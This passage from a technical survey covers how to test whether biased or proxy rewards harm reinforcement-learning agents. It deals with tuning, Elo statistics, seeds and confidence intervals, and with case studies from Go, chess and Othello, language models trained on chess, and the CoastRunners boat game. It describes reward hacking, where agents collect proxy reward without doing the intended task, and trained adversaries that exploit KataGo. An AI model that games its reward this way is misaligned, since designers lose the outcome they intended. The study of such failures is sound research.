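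Identical settings can still be unfair, because a learning rate that suits results between −1 and +1 may be much too high for a reward that runs to 50 points. Each agent therefore needs its own tuning, with an equal number of settings tried. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, lowering a single setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a method that had been beating them. Patterson and colleagues add that showing that a method fails is harder than showing that it works, because some untried setting might have prevented the failure. Since a claim that a biased reward harms play is a claim of failure, the agent with that reward should be tuned at least as much as the other.

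The experimenter also has to decide what to tune for. If the biased agent is given the settings that win the most games, the true reward indirectly influences its training. Choosing the settings that earn the most biased reward puts the experimenter in the position of a designer who can measure only that reward. Either choice is defensible, but the second will probably show more harm from the bias. The final agents then need fresh training runs, because the best score among many trials is partly luck.

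### How many games a match needs

The Elo system turns match results into ratings. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the predicted probability that player A beats player B as

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400)),

where r_A and r_B are the two ratings. A lead of 20 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.05)), or 52.9 per cent.

In a match of *n* games without draws, the standard error of the winning share is about √(0.25/n), and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed share. A lead of 20 Elo points corresponds to a winning share of 52.9 per cent. For the interval around that share to exclude 50 per cent, 1.96 × √(0.25/n) must be less than 0.0288, which takes about 1,160 games. A lead of 100 points needs about 45 games, and a lead of 10 points about 4,640.

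Even with 1,160 games, the chance of detecting a true lead of 20 points is only about half, because the observed score is as likely to fall below 52.9 per cent as above it. An 80 per cent chance of detection takes about 2,360 games. Draws reduce the number needed because they make the score less variable. If half the games end in draws and the expected score is still 52.9 per cent, about 580 games give the same chance of detection as 1,160 games without draws.

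The games also have to differ. AlphaZero plays its most visited move in matches, so two such agents may repeat the same game from the starting position, and a thousand copies of that game provide no more information than one. A common remedy is to start from many different openings and play each one twice with colours swapped.

### One network is one observation

If the agent trained on the biased reward loses by 20 points over 5,000 games, its network is almost certainly weaker, but the reward may not be the cause. Every training run starts from random weights and generates its own random games, so even two agents trained on the same reward end up at different strengths. Patterson and colleagues compare a trained agent to a single rat in a maze, and the algorithm that produced it to a subspecies. Running one rat through the maze 5,000 times would not show how the subspecies performs, and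 in the same way, comparing two rewards requires training several agents on each.

An independent training run is usually called a *seed*, after the number that initialises the program's random number generator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Similarly, *Why2Speak* (2026) counts training runs instead of test examples when it compares reward objectives.

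Suppose networks trained on the same reward vary in strength with a standard deviation of 40 Elo points. The gap between two of them then has a standard deviation of 40 × √2, or about 57 points, so a lead of 20 points is weak evidence that the reward had an effect. Playing more games hardly helps, because after 1,160 games the standard error of the measured gap between these two networks is already only about 10 points. If ten pairs of networks play 116 games each, the total number of games is the same, but the standard error for the effect of the reward falls from about 57 points to about 21. Even with unlimited games, the experimenter would need about 31 networks for each reward before the 95% confidence interval around an observed effect of 20 points excluded zero.

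### Intervals from a few runs

The textbook 95 per cent interval for the average of *n* runs is the mean plus or minus t·s/√n, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. The multiplier *t* is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten. This interval assumes that strengths roughly follow a bell curve, and Patterson and colleagues prefer the *bootstrap* as a default because it doesn't make that assumption. The bootstrap draws *n* runs at random from the *n* available, allowing repeats, and computes their average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the averages form the interval.

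Agarwal and colleagues use a version of the bootstrap that resamples the runs separately within each task and then combines the tasks. They tested it against 200 runs of DER on 26 Atari games and found that it worked well with about ten or more runs per game, but gave intervals that were too narrow with three. Ten runs per game gave them 260 scores in total, whereas ten runs of a chess agent give only ten, and they warn that the bootstrap is less useful for a single task with few runs.

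Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) were later more pessimistic. In *Position*, they ran each of eight algorithms on each of fourteen simple tasks about 334,000 times, then checked how often intervals from small samples contained the true values. They required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once, a stricter test than Agarwal and colleagues used, and concluded that intervals from fewer than 100 seeds for each algorithm and task could not be trusted. Few laboratories can train 100 AlphaZero-type agents for each reward. Jordan and colleagues suggest that experimenters spend less effort on ranking methods and more on controlled experiments that explain why one method does better than another.

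Results from a few runs can also look more precise than they are. On two tasks in *CRAX*, three seeds gave a narrower interval than twenty because the first runs happened to agree. Patterson and colleagues describe an agent that failed badly in about 5 per cent of its runs on a simple navigation task. A set of ten runs will contain no such failure 60 per cent of the time, and will then give a narrow interval around an average that is too high.

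A statistic that ignores extreme runs can hide what a biased reward does. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of scores before averaging. This works well across many Atari games, where one enormous score can dominate the mean. In a single game, it discards the failed runs, and if a biased reward ruins one run in ten, those failures are part of its effect. With so few runs, researchers can easily report every one.

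Pairing the runs by seed can give a more precise comparison from the same number of runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) starts every variant of its agent from the same 50 seeds, takes the difference between variants for each seed, and bootstraps those differences. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) does the same with 350 seeds in its smaller experiments. Taking the difference cancels any luck that both runs share. The gain may be modest in self-play, since each agent generates its own training games and two runs with the same seed soon diverge.

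If ten networks trained on one reward each play ten trained on another, the 100 match scores are not independent, because every network appears in ten of them. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) handles a similar problem with language-model agents by resampling the seeds first and then the test items within each seed. For a tournament, that means resampling first the networks on each side and then the games between them. An experimenter who compares five biased rewards with one baseline should also use 99 per cent confidence intervals, to keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5 per cent.

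### Ratings from self-play

Training programs often track progress with an Elo rating calculated from games between successive versions of the same agent. These ratings are not comparable across agents trained on different rewards, because Elo predicts results only from the difference between two ratings, so each run has its own arbitrary zero. A network that beats its predecessor also gains points whether it has become better at the game in general or has only learned that predecessor's weaknesses.

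*Searching by learning* (Wang, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, shows how misleading self-play rating curves can be. Wang trained small AlphaZero-type agents on 5×5 and 6×6 boards to play Othello, Connect Four and Gobang, in which players try to get four stones in a row. The agents' loss function was the policy term alone, the value term alone, their sum or their product, and Wang ran each version eight times. On 6×6 Othello, the self-play ratings rose much faster for the sum and the product than for either term alone. When the finished networks played each other, those trained on the value term alone were clearly the strongest.

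Wang concludes that a "high self-play bias" makes such ratings incomparable between runs, and recommends a full tournament. For each board, all 32 finished networks and a random player played one another 20 times, for a total of 10,560 games. Twenty games are far too few to show which of two players is stronger, but each network plays 640 in total, and each loss function has eight networks. Wang varied the loss and not the reward, but ratings from any two runs are incomparable for the same reason if their agents have never played each other.

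### Opponents from outside both families

A tournament between two families of agents measures only how well they play against each other. Balduzzi and colleagues examined published results for two versions of AlphaGo, one relying on its value network and the other on its policy network, and for an older Go program called Zen.

| Match | Actual win rate of first player | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
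| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

The three programs form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A single rating for each program cannot reproduce this cycle, and Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. A head-to-head match would favour the value version, while results against Zen would favour the policy version.

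Balduzzi and colleagues propose an extended rating that gives each player two more numbers, *x* and *y*, and adds x_A·y_B − y_A·x_B to the rating difference between A and B. With this extra term, the rating can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and it predicts the right favourite in all three matches above.

Ratings also depend on who enters the tournament. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) notes that a player who always chooses rock gains a high Elo rating if enough scissors players join. With one rock, one paper and one scissors player, each wins half its games. With three more scissors players, rock wins 80 per cent and paper 20 per cent, although nobody has changed strategy. The same distortion could arise if an experimenter entered twenty networks trained with one reward and five trained with another. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice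 Theory* (2023) reports that the extended rating is also vulnerable to copies of an agent.

*Nash averaging*, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, solves this by weighting the opponents. Each agent's weight is how often an optimal player would choose it in a game where two people each secretly pick an agent to play for them. The four scissors players then share the one-third weight that a single scissors player would have had. An easier precaution is to enter equal numbers of agents trained on each reward and publish the full table of results alongside the ratings.

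The outside opponents should be fixed programs that learned from neither reward, such as a conventional engine at several strengths. A new game may have no such programs. For a team game with this problem, *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* used Nash averaging to select test opponents from ten teams that earlier training methods had produced.

### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

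Even a varied set of opponents may leave out the one that would beat the agent by the most. An agent's *exploitability* is how far its average result against the best possible opponent falls below what perfect play would guarantee. Calculating it exactly means searching the whole game, which is impossible for chess or Go. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps the agent fixed and uses search and reinforcement learning to train a second agent to beat it. The second agent's success gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win by more.

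Ordinary matches can badly understate such weaknesses. In a miniature form of poker, a nearly perfect player won an average of 0.72 units per game from a weak learned agent, while an opponent trained to exploit that agent won about 2.23, close to the maximum of 2.39. A perfect strategy won't lose on average, but it doesn't necessarily take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes.

Timbers and colleagues also attacked their own replica of AlphaZero. In Go, the exploiter learned to beat it at every search budget they tried, although the exploit took longer to find at larger budgets. The exploiter won because the computer rules counted certain dead stones at the end of the game. Human players would have removed those stones and awarded the game to AlphaZero. AlphaZero's value network predicted a win until the end, which was wrong under the computer rules. But if the designer's true reward is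 winning under human rules, the scoring program is a biased reward source.

In chess, the exploiter beat an early version of the network but none of the later ones. Timbers and colleagues suspect it never got a first win to learn from, so its failure is weak evidence that the later networks were hard to exploit. They suggest measuring how much training an exploiter needs, because a strong player with one hidden weakness can have the same exploitability as a player that always resigns.

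*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports such a weakness in KataGo. An opponent trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level.

KataGo is highly exploitable even though its training reward consists mostly of winning and losing, so an agent can be highly exploitable without a badly biased reward. To attribute exploitability to the reward, we would need to train several networks on each reward and find that exploiters with equal training beat the networks from one reward sooner or more often. This would take a lot of compute, because ten networks per reward would require twenty exploiters, and Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialised chips for a day to train one.

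### Scoring both agents on both rewards

All these comparisons measure the true reward, and an agent can lose games either because its objective is corrupted or because it plays weakly. To tell which, the experimenter also has to score both agents on the biased reward. This takes no additional games, because the program can record both scores in every game.

In an invented example, one chess agent learns from results alone, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, while another also receives a bonus for capturing material. Each then plays the same outside opponents, with these average scores per game:

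| | True reward: result | Biased reward: result plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on the result | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Agent trained on the result plus bonus | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The agents score 0.30 and 0.80 on their own training rewards, which would make the second agent look much better. Within each column, the second agent scores 0.20 lower on results and 0.45 higher on bonus. It has learned its training reward well and wins less because of it.

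If the second row were 0.10 and 0.40, the agent would do worse even on the reward it trained on, which would suggest poor tuning or a reward that is hard to learn. With 0.30 and 0.80, it would win as often as the first agent but capture more pieces. With 0.40 and 0.90, the bonus would have helped it learn to win. For a Go network trained on its margin of victory, such as Leela Zero Score, the two columns would be games won and average margin.

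Wang's thesis made a similar comparison with loss functions, training each network on one of four and measuring it on all four. In 5×5 Othello, networks trained only on policy loss reduced it to about 0.6, while their value loss stayed near 1.0. In 6×6 Othello, the strongest networks in the tournament had barely reduced their policy loss, so a poor score on one training measure does not necessarily mean weak play.

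A high score on the biased reward does not prove that an agent's objective is corrupted either. Capturing pieces usually helps to win at chess, so an agent whose only objective is winning also collects much of the bonus. The second agent's results are more suspicious because it wins less often, but it might instead have misjudged how much a captured piece improves its chances of winning.

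## Board games: the same algorithm trained on different rewards

Every game of Go ends with both a winner and a margin, so a program can learn from either without changing the rules. If only winning counts, the margin is a biased reward because it rewards points beyond those needed to win. Go programmers commonly say that training on the margin doesn't work. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) found no published evidence either way and ran the experiment themselves. They trained Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, from scratch on a 9×9 board with the final score difference as its reward.

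With perfect play, rewarding a Go agent for its winning margin instead of for winning would be harmless. Go has no chance or hidden information, so a player who always secures the largest possible margin also wins every game that can be won. A real agent can't calculate the final margin and has to average over the outcomes it expects. Morandin, Amato and colleagues, in *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, argue that this averaging weakens play, since a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a likely win by half a point. Suppose one move always wins by half a point, while another wins by 20 points in 40 per cent of games and loses by 10 in the rest. Their average margins are 0.5 and 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2, so an agent that maximises the average margin gives up a certain win for a 40 per cent chance of one.

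### Leela Zero trained on the score

Each training cycle had 2,000 games of self-play, and a new network replaced the best earlier one if it won at least 55 per cent of a 400-game match. Pasqualini and colleagues divided score differences by 81, the number of points on the board, to keep the training reward between −1 and 1. They had decided in advance to stop training after 40 cycles without a replacement, and they reached that point after 1.4 million games.

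They measured playing strength by having the best score-trained network play four networks from SAI, their own offshoot of Leela Zero, which learns from wins and losses. Both sides used 400 simulations per move. A winning share *w* against an opponent rated *r* implies a rating of *r* + 400 · log₁₀(*w*/(1 − *w*)). The intervals below assume 200 independent games against each opponent, which fits the published shares.

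| Rating of SAI opponent | Share of games won | Implied rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.985 | 2,730 | 2,530–2,930 |
| 2,500 | 0.925 | 2,940 | 2,850–3,030 |
| 3,000 | 0.480 | 2,990 | 2,940–3,030 |
| 3,500 | 0.155 | 3,200 | 3,140–3,270 |

If a single rating described the network, the four estimates would differ only by chance. Chance may explain much of why the lowest estimate differs, since it depends on just three lost games. It can hardly explain the gap between 2,990 and 3,200 unless many of the games were nearly identical, which is possible because neither program randomised its moves.

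The implied rating also rises steadily with the opponent's rating. These results put the weakest and strongest SAI networks about 1,020 points apart, whereas their SAI ratings differ by 1,500. The SAI ratings are only approximate and come from games among SAI networks, which may exaggerate the differences between them. Alternatively, the score-trained network may take risks that lose it some games against weak opponents and occasionally win it games against strong ones, which would pull all its results towards 50 per cent. Both explanations fit the table. The experimenters could have distinguished them by testing an unrelated program trained on wins against the same four opponents. If its results also put the weakest and strongest about 1,020 points apart, the rating scale would be the cause.

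Here, a rating doesn't predict results even against opponents of equal strength. In an earlier test, the same score-trained network lost every game to a different SAI network rated 3,500. Ratings from its own training were even more misleading. Matches between successive networks gave one late network a rating of 4,720, but a rough calibration against SAI reduced it to 2,950.

For the final comparison, Pasqualini and colleagues played 14 networks from the score-trained run against 32 SAI networks, in 207 matches of 20 games. They concluded that the score-trained run ended about 1,500 points below a SAI run of similar length, which would mean winning fewer than one game in 5,000 against the strongest SAI network. They extrapolated this figure from games against weaker SAI networks. If the rating scale exaggerates differences at the top as much as it seems to between 2,000 and 3,500, the true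 gap is about 1,020 points, or one win in roughly 360 games, which would still make the score-trained agent far weaker.

It is harder to tell how much of this weakness comes from the reward, because SAI and the score-trained program also differ in other ways. SAI's network has different outputs and, at least in the 7×7 version that Morandin and colleagues describe, some of its training games start from the middle of earlier ones. The score-trained program never resigned during training and could not use some of Leela Zero's shortcuts for ending a game. The comparison also involves only one run of each program.

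The scale of the reward may also have hurt the search. A half-point win was worth only 0.5/81, or about 0.006, but the exploration term in the search formula was not scaled down to match. In the earlier example, where two moves have priors of 0.4, a constant of 1.25, and 60 and 40 visits, the exploration terms are 0.08 and 0.12. If the first move is better by two points, its value is higher by only 2/81, or about 0.025. This is less than the 0.04 difference between the exploration terms, so the next simulation goes to the worse move, even when those two points decide the game. Pasqualini and colleagues changed the search code as little as possible and do not report retuning the constant, so a smaller constant might recover some of the lost strength.

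A new network had to win games to be accepted, so the true reward determined when training ended. A network that won by larger margins but no more often would have been rejected, so the agent may still have been improving on its training reward during the 40 cycles without a replacement. The paper's "premature convergence" may therefore partly reflect a conflict between the reward used for learning and the one used for selection.

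The best evidence that the bias affected the agent's style comes from a match against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors. Metta won 14–1. The network ran 400 simulations per move in ten of the games and 20,000 in the other five, and its only win came at the higher setting. It often reached a clearly better position and still lost. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to extend its lead when it could have settled for a narrow win, like the agent in the example above.

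It also seemed unwilling to sacrifice a few stones for a better result later. Pasqualini and colleagues attribute this to the reward as well, but the reward explains only part of it. An agent trained on margins has reason to refuse a sacrifice that makes a win safer but smaller, but if it misses a sacrifice that would increase its final score, it is playing badly. No SAI network played Metta under the same conditions, so nobody knows which of these habits a win-trained network would have shown.

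Average margins against SAI would help to separate bad play from a different objective, but Pasqualini and colleagues report wins alone.

### Using the score without maximising it

SAI and KataGo both take account of the margin, but neither makes it the whole reward. SAI's network learns only from wins and losses, in games with varying *komi*, the bonus points that White receives for moving second. For each position it estimates two numbers: α, the expected lead in points, and β, which measures how settled the game is. With komi left out, the chance of winning after receiving *x* extra points is

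1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x))).

During play, a setting called λ controls the range of imaginary handicaps over which the search averages SAI's chance of winning. At λ = 0 there is no handicap and SAI just maximises its chance of winning. At λ = 1 the range runs from no handicap to one that would make the current position even. If SAI is behind, the search uses an imaginary bonus instead.

Suppose SAI leads by ten points with β = 1 and considers a careless move that gives away four of them. Its chance of winning falls from 0.99995 to 0.9975, a difference that a search can easily miss. Its average chance of winning over handicaps from zero to ten points falls from 0.93 to 0.60, so the search will avoid the move. Unlike a raw score, this average cannot exceed 1, which limits how much a huge win can make up for a risk of losing.

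Chasing points still carries some risk. *SAI* (2019), a paper on the 9×9 version, compares several settings against the same opponent. As Black, SAI won 97.2 per cent of its games at λ = 0 and 89.7 per cent at λ = 1, but only 70.2 per cent when a second setting, μ, was also raised to 0.5. As White, it won 97.2, 96.5 and 85.2 per cent at the same three settings. The paper also tests a threshold of 50, apparently the estimated win rate below which SAI returns to ordinary play. At λ = 1 and μ = 0, adding this threshold raised Black's win rate to 96.2 per cent and increased its margins. Chasing points seems to have hurt SAI mostly in games it was not yet winning.

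λ affects only the search, so SAI can play at every setting with the same trained network. Comparing the settings therefore separates the effect of the objective used to choose moves from any effect of the reward during training. The comparison shows that preferring large margins can make SAI lose games even when its network has learned only from wins and losses, but it doesn't test what a network would learn from games played that way.

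KataGo's search uses its score term during training too. At the weight of 0.5, any certain win is worth at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A gamble that wins with probability *p* is worth at most 1.5p − 0.5(1 − p), or 2p − 0.5, with the most favourable score term in both outcomes. KataGo can therefore prefer the gamble to the certain win only if the gamble wins more than half the time, which rules out the 40 per cent gamble that an agent trained on raw margins would take. KataGo is strong, so such a small bias probably doesn't ruin play, but its developers changed so much besides the reward that we can't use its strength to measure the effect of the score term.

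### Rewards for winning quickly

A small enough game allows a comparison with perfect play. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) uses the opposition game on a board three squares wide and nine long. Two chess kings start at opposite ends, and a player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far end. A game with no winner after 180 moves, counting both players' moves, is a draw.

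The experiment used four rewards to train AlphaZero-type agents. The plain reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The hand-tuned reward fell in a straight line from 1 for an instant win to 0 at the move limit, so a win in 11 moves earned 0.94 and a win in 15 earned 0.92. The penalty for a loss shrank in the same way, which encouraged the losing side to hold out.

The ranked reward was 2f − 1, where *f* is the fraction of recent training games with a worse outcome for the same side, so it needed no such scale. If a win in 11 moves is better than 80 per cent of recent games and a win in 15 is better than 65 per cent, their rewards are 0.6 and 0.3. The reward for the same win falls as the agent improves, so the network predicted the result and the number of moves left, and the program converted these predictions into a reward using the latest ranking. The fourth reward was also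 ranked, with an extra gap between the slowest win and the longest loss.

After every 25 training games, each agent played 18 games against a perfect player. Schmidt and colleagues measured each agent's shortfall from perfect play in "demerits", using the hand-tuned reward as the scale. The agent trained on that reward quickly reached perfect play. The agent trained on the ranked reward started slowly, because it had no past games to compare with, but later caught up. The agent trained on the plain reward did worst and never quite reached zero demerits.

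The scale favours the hand-tuned agent over the plain one, which had no incentive to win fast or lose slowly. Even so, some demerits came from games that an agent should have won. One plateau, at about 5 demerits, came from an agent that kept making theoretically winning moves without finishing the game until it reached the move limit. With perfect play by both sides, an agent would win nine of the 18 games. Each win that turns into a draw adds roughly 0.9 demerits, so five demerits would correspond to five or six such draws. Giving a larger reward for faster wins can bring an agent closer to the true reward, even if the designer cares only about winning.

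This success depends on the game being easy. Schmidt and colleagues point out that in theory an agent can learn optimal play from any reward that puts the outcomes in the right order. Until it plays perfectly, however, the size of the differences between rewards also matters. For example, a slow but certain win that beats 55 per cent of recent games earns 0.1. A risky attack that produces a fast win worth 0.9 in 60 per cent of games and a loss worth −0.8 in the rest earns an average of 0.22. The ranked reward therefore favours the attack, although it loses 40 per cent of games. Such gambles disappeared in the opposition game because the agents soon learned to calculate the outcome, but they would persist in chess or full-sized Go.

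### Shaping the search in Othello

The Othello experiment by Boeckx and Neyt is more tightly controlled than the Go comparison. All four of their AlphaZero agents had the same network design, search settings and training settings. The only difference was that one had the leaf bonus based on rules of thumb, one had the extra output that predicts those rules, one had both and one had neither. For the matches that measured progress, Boeckx and Neyt switched off the leaf bonus and gave every agent 200 simulations per move. No agent had help from the rules of thumb during these matches, so any difference between the agents must come from what their networks had learned.

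The proof for potential-based shaping does not apply to this bonus, although the bonus looks similar. The proof requires a bonus at every step. Without discounting, these bonuses add up to Φ(leaf) − Φ(root), where Φ is the rule-of-thumb score. Boeckx and Neyt add only the last step's bonus, Φ(leaf) − Φ(parent), and the parent, unlike the root, differs from one line of play to another.

Suppose the root has a potential of 0, from one player's point of view, and the network gives two leaves the same value. In line A, the parent has a potential of 0.8 and the leaf 0.9. In line B, the parent has 0.1 and the leaf 0.6. Bonuses at every step would add 0.9 to line A and 0.6 to line B, before scaling. A bonus for the last step alone ignores earlier improvements, so it adds only 0.1 to line A and 0.5 to line B. The search therefore prefers line B, even though its final position is worse by the same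 rules of thumb.

Averaging dampens this bias. In a single line without branches, each position is the leaf once. If the potential rises from 0 to 0.6 over six moves, the six bonuses add up to 0.6. Multiplying by the weight of 0.15 and averaging over six evaluations gives 0.015. A deeper search of the same line would reduce this further. Where the line branches, the search subtracts the parent's potential once for each child it evaluates, so the potentials don't fully cancel.

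This could partly explain why the combined agent's advantage shrank with larger search budgets, in addition to Boeckx and Neyt's explanation that a deep search needs no guidance. Measuring the average bonus at the root for each budget would show whether the guidance had weakened.

The extra output helped only sometimes without the leaf bonus. The results are weak evidence about final strength, because Boeckx and Neyt measured only how soon an agent reached a fixed level. They do not give the number of training runs behind each result, so small differences may be due to chance. The extra output changes what the network represents but is not a reward and does not change the search's objective, so the gain from combining it with the leaf bonus can't be attributed to reward shaping alone.

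### Language models trained on chess

More recent comparisons involve large language models that learn chess. The model reads the position and usually a list of legal moves as text, and answers with a move, often after some written reasoning. It has no search tree, so the reward acts directly on its policy. The experiments below use variants of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same position and calculates an advantage for each:

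A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where *r* is the answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, compared a sparse reward with a dense one. They trained three models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. The sparse reward was 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for any other move. The dense reward was the chance of winning after the move, as estimated by a separate network trained on 15 billion evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish. Both included small bonuses for correct formatting and for answering in English.

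The dense reward generally led to better results on 10,000 new puzzles. With the sparse reward, two of the three models failed completely, and their published sample answers are rambling text with little connection to the position. GRPO makes such a failure likely. Hwang and colleagues sampled eight answers per position. If a model finds the solution 5 per cent of the time, all eight answers are wrong in 66 per cent of groups. Every answer in such a group gets the same chess reward, so the total rewards can differ only in the formatting and language bonuses.

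The dense reward gave the models more information as well as more frequent feedback, because it used a strong chess network's rating of every move. A sparse reward from the same network, given only for its top-rated move, would have isolated the effect of feedback frequency. Even with the dense reward, the models did not become strong, and all of them levelled off at 25 to 30 per cent of puzzles solved. Before this training, none of them could correctly update a board after one to five given moves. Hwang and colleagues suspect that this lack of basic knowledge held the models back more than the reward did.

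In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found a much larger difference between two rewards, but this time the dense one did worse. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of good play, then trained it further with GRPO. Their discrete reward gave 0.6 for one of Stockfish's top three moves, 0.3 for any other legal move and 0.1 for correct formatting. Their dense, continuous reward depended on the move's rank among all legal moves, from about 1 for the best to 0 for the worst, plus the same 0.1 for formatting. The tests used 1,000 positions and gave the model the legal moves in each. The last column shows how much a move's win rate exceeds the average for all legal moves in the position, with an illegal move counted as −100 per cent.

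| Player | Legal answers | Top-three moves | Gain over average move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 100% | 14.8% | −1.1% |
| Model before GRPO | 96.9% | 23.4% | +15.1% |
| Discrete reward | 92.9% | 40.2% | +41.1% |
| Continuous reward | 90.3% | 12.7% | −9.8% |

The comparison has several confounders. The continuous run used 10,000 positions, while the discrete model's training set had 56,000. Only the discrete reward gave separate credit for legal moves. The share of top-three moves also measures almost exactly what the discrete reward credits. Liu and colleagues used the discrete model's answers to balance the difficulty of the test positions.

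None of this explains why the continuous model ended up worse than it started, because a shorter run should have left it closer to the original model. It apparently lost what it had learned from the examples, which looks more like failed training than a corrupted objective. The 9.7 per cent of answers that were illegal account for −9.7 points of the −9.8 in the last column, so the model's legal moves were on average no better than random ones. Among legal answers, 14.1 per cent were top-three moves, close to the random player's 14.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that ranking all the moves is unnecessary and may lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model collects reward without doing the intended task. But a model that had learned to collect the rank reward would choose moves well above average.

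The discrete reward was fragile too. Training soon collapsed when Liu and colleagues rewarded only top-three moves, and without the formatting bonus the rewards fluctuated with no clear upward trend. In full games, the discrete model reached a rating of 1,776, compared with 1,612 before GRPO, but the 95 per cent intervals overlap because the discrete model had played only 16 games.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the cleanest of these comparisons in *VAM*. They derived three rewards from the same Stockfish evaluations: the expected score (the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw), the chance of winning alone, and the move's rank by expected score. They trained with each reward on the same 100,000 positions and tested the results on 10,000 puzzles. The expected score produced the best learning curve, though they do not quantify its lead.

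The win-rate reward can change which move is best. A move that wins half the time and otherwise loses has an expected score of 0.5, while one that wins 30 per cent of the time and draws 60 per cent has 0.6. The win-rate reward gives these moves 0.5 and 0.3, so it favours the riskier one. A test made of puzzles may understate this bias, because most puzzles have a winning solution and an agent seldom has to choose between a draw and a risky attempt to win. The rank reward preserves the order of the moves but spaces them equally, regardless of how far apart their expected scores are.

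GRPO removes some of that difference. If two of eight answers give a better move and six give the same worse one, the better answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, whether the moves differ by 0.5 or by 0.005. The gap affects training only when a group contains at least three different rewards. This may be why Hwang and colleagues found that rank and win-rate rewards led to similar final accuracy, although one model learned faster at first from ranks and another did better throughout with win rates. (Their formula as printed gives 0 to the best move and 1 to the worst, but the model could hardly have improved if they had trained it that way.)

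A reward based on rank was nearly as good as the alternative for Hwang and colleagues, worse for Zhang and colleagues, and disastrous for Liu and colleagues. The studies differed in their models, training data and move notation. Hwang and colleagues used standard chess notation, which reveals part of the answer by marking checks and checkmates. Zhang and colleagues avoided it for that reason.

Zhang and colleagues also used the same expected-score reward to train models on positions from two sources. Training on a fixed set of positions led to better puzzle results, while training on positions from games against an engine led to better moves in complete games. They compared the three rewards only on puzzles, so another reward might do best in complete games.

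## Video games and gridworlds: scoring the proxy and the true goal together

A match between two board-game agents shows which is stronger after training. Video games and gridworlds, which are small maps where an agent moves from tile to tile, also let an experimenter see a reward go wrong during training. The agent trains on a proxy reward, while the program computes the true reward at every step and saves it where the agent can't see it. Plotting both rewards over time shows whether they rise together and, if not, when they diverge.

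### Reading the two curves

If both curves rise, the proxy works for an agent of that ability. If the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, the agent is getting better at something that lowers its true reward. As with matches scored on both rewards, incompetence alone can't explain this pattern.

The results are harder to interpret when the true reward levels off while the proxy keeps rising. The agent may have found a source of proxy reward that adds nothing to the true reward. Or it may already earn as much true reward as its network allows, and be collecting extra proxy reward without doing any harm. To find out, the experimenter can train another agent on the true reward with the same settings. If that agent's true reward rises well above the plateau, the proxy caused the plateau.

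The agent trained on the true reward also helps in judging how serious a drop is. If scores are rescaled so that a random agent gets 0 and the agent trained on the true reward gets 1, a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 means the same in any game.

A second measure can also rise or fall just because the agent gets further in the game. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) dealt with this problem in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, a study of 25 text adventures. They marked the places in the games' source code where a player does something morally good or bad, such as stealing. Their agents trained on the game score, and the program recorded the immoral acts separately. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral, so a better player may do more harm by completing more of the game. They therefore also divided the harm by the percentage of the game completed.

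### Why the true reward can rise first and fall later

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also awards points for hitting targets. The boat circled in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The agent scored 20 per cent more than human players on average without finishing the race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts this case in its collection of 26.

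A simplified version shows how the two curves can diverge. Suppose a minute of racing earns 1 point and 1 unit of true reward, while a minute of circling earns 2 points and only 0.2 units. The agent starts out idle, then fills its time with both activities in proportion to the points they earn. The score and the true reward both rise until no idle time remains. At that point, the agent races for a third of the time and circles for the rest, earning 1.67 points and 0.47 units of true reward per minute. After that, it can circle more only by racing less, so the score keeps rising while the true reward falls, until the agent circles all the time and earns 2 points and 0.2 units per minute.

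*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is named after the economist Charles Goodhart's law, usually summarised as the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In the geometric picture from the theory section, a policy is a point and each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. In the boat example, the directions for score and true reward are 52 degrees apart. This is less than 90 degrees, so the true reward also rises while the agent can move straight in the direction of the score. Once the idle time is gone, the agent can only move along the edge of what is possible. That edge points 124 degrees away from the direction of the true reward, so the true reward falls.

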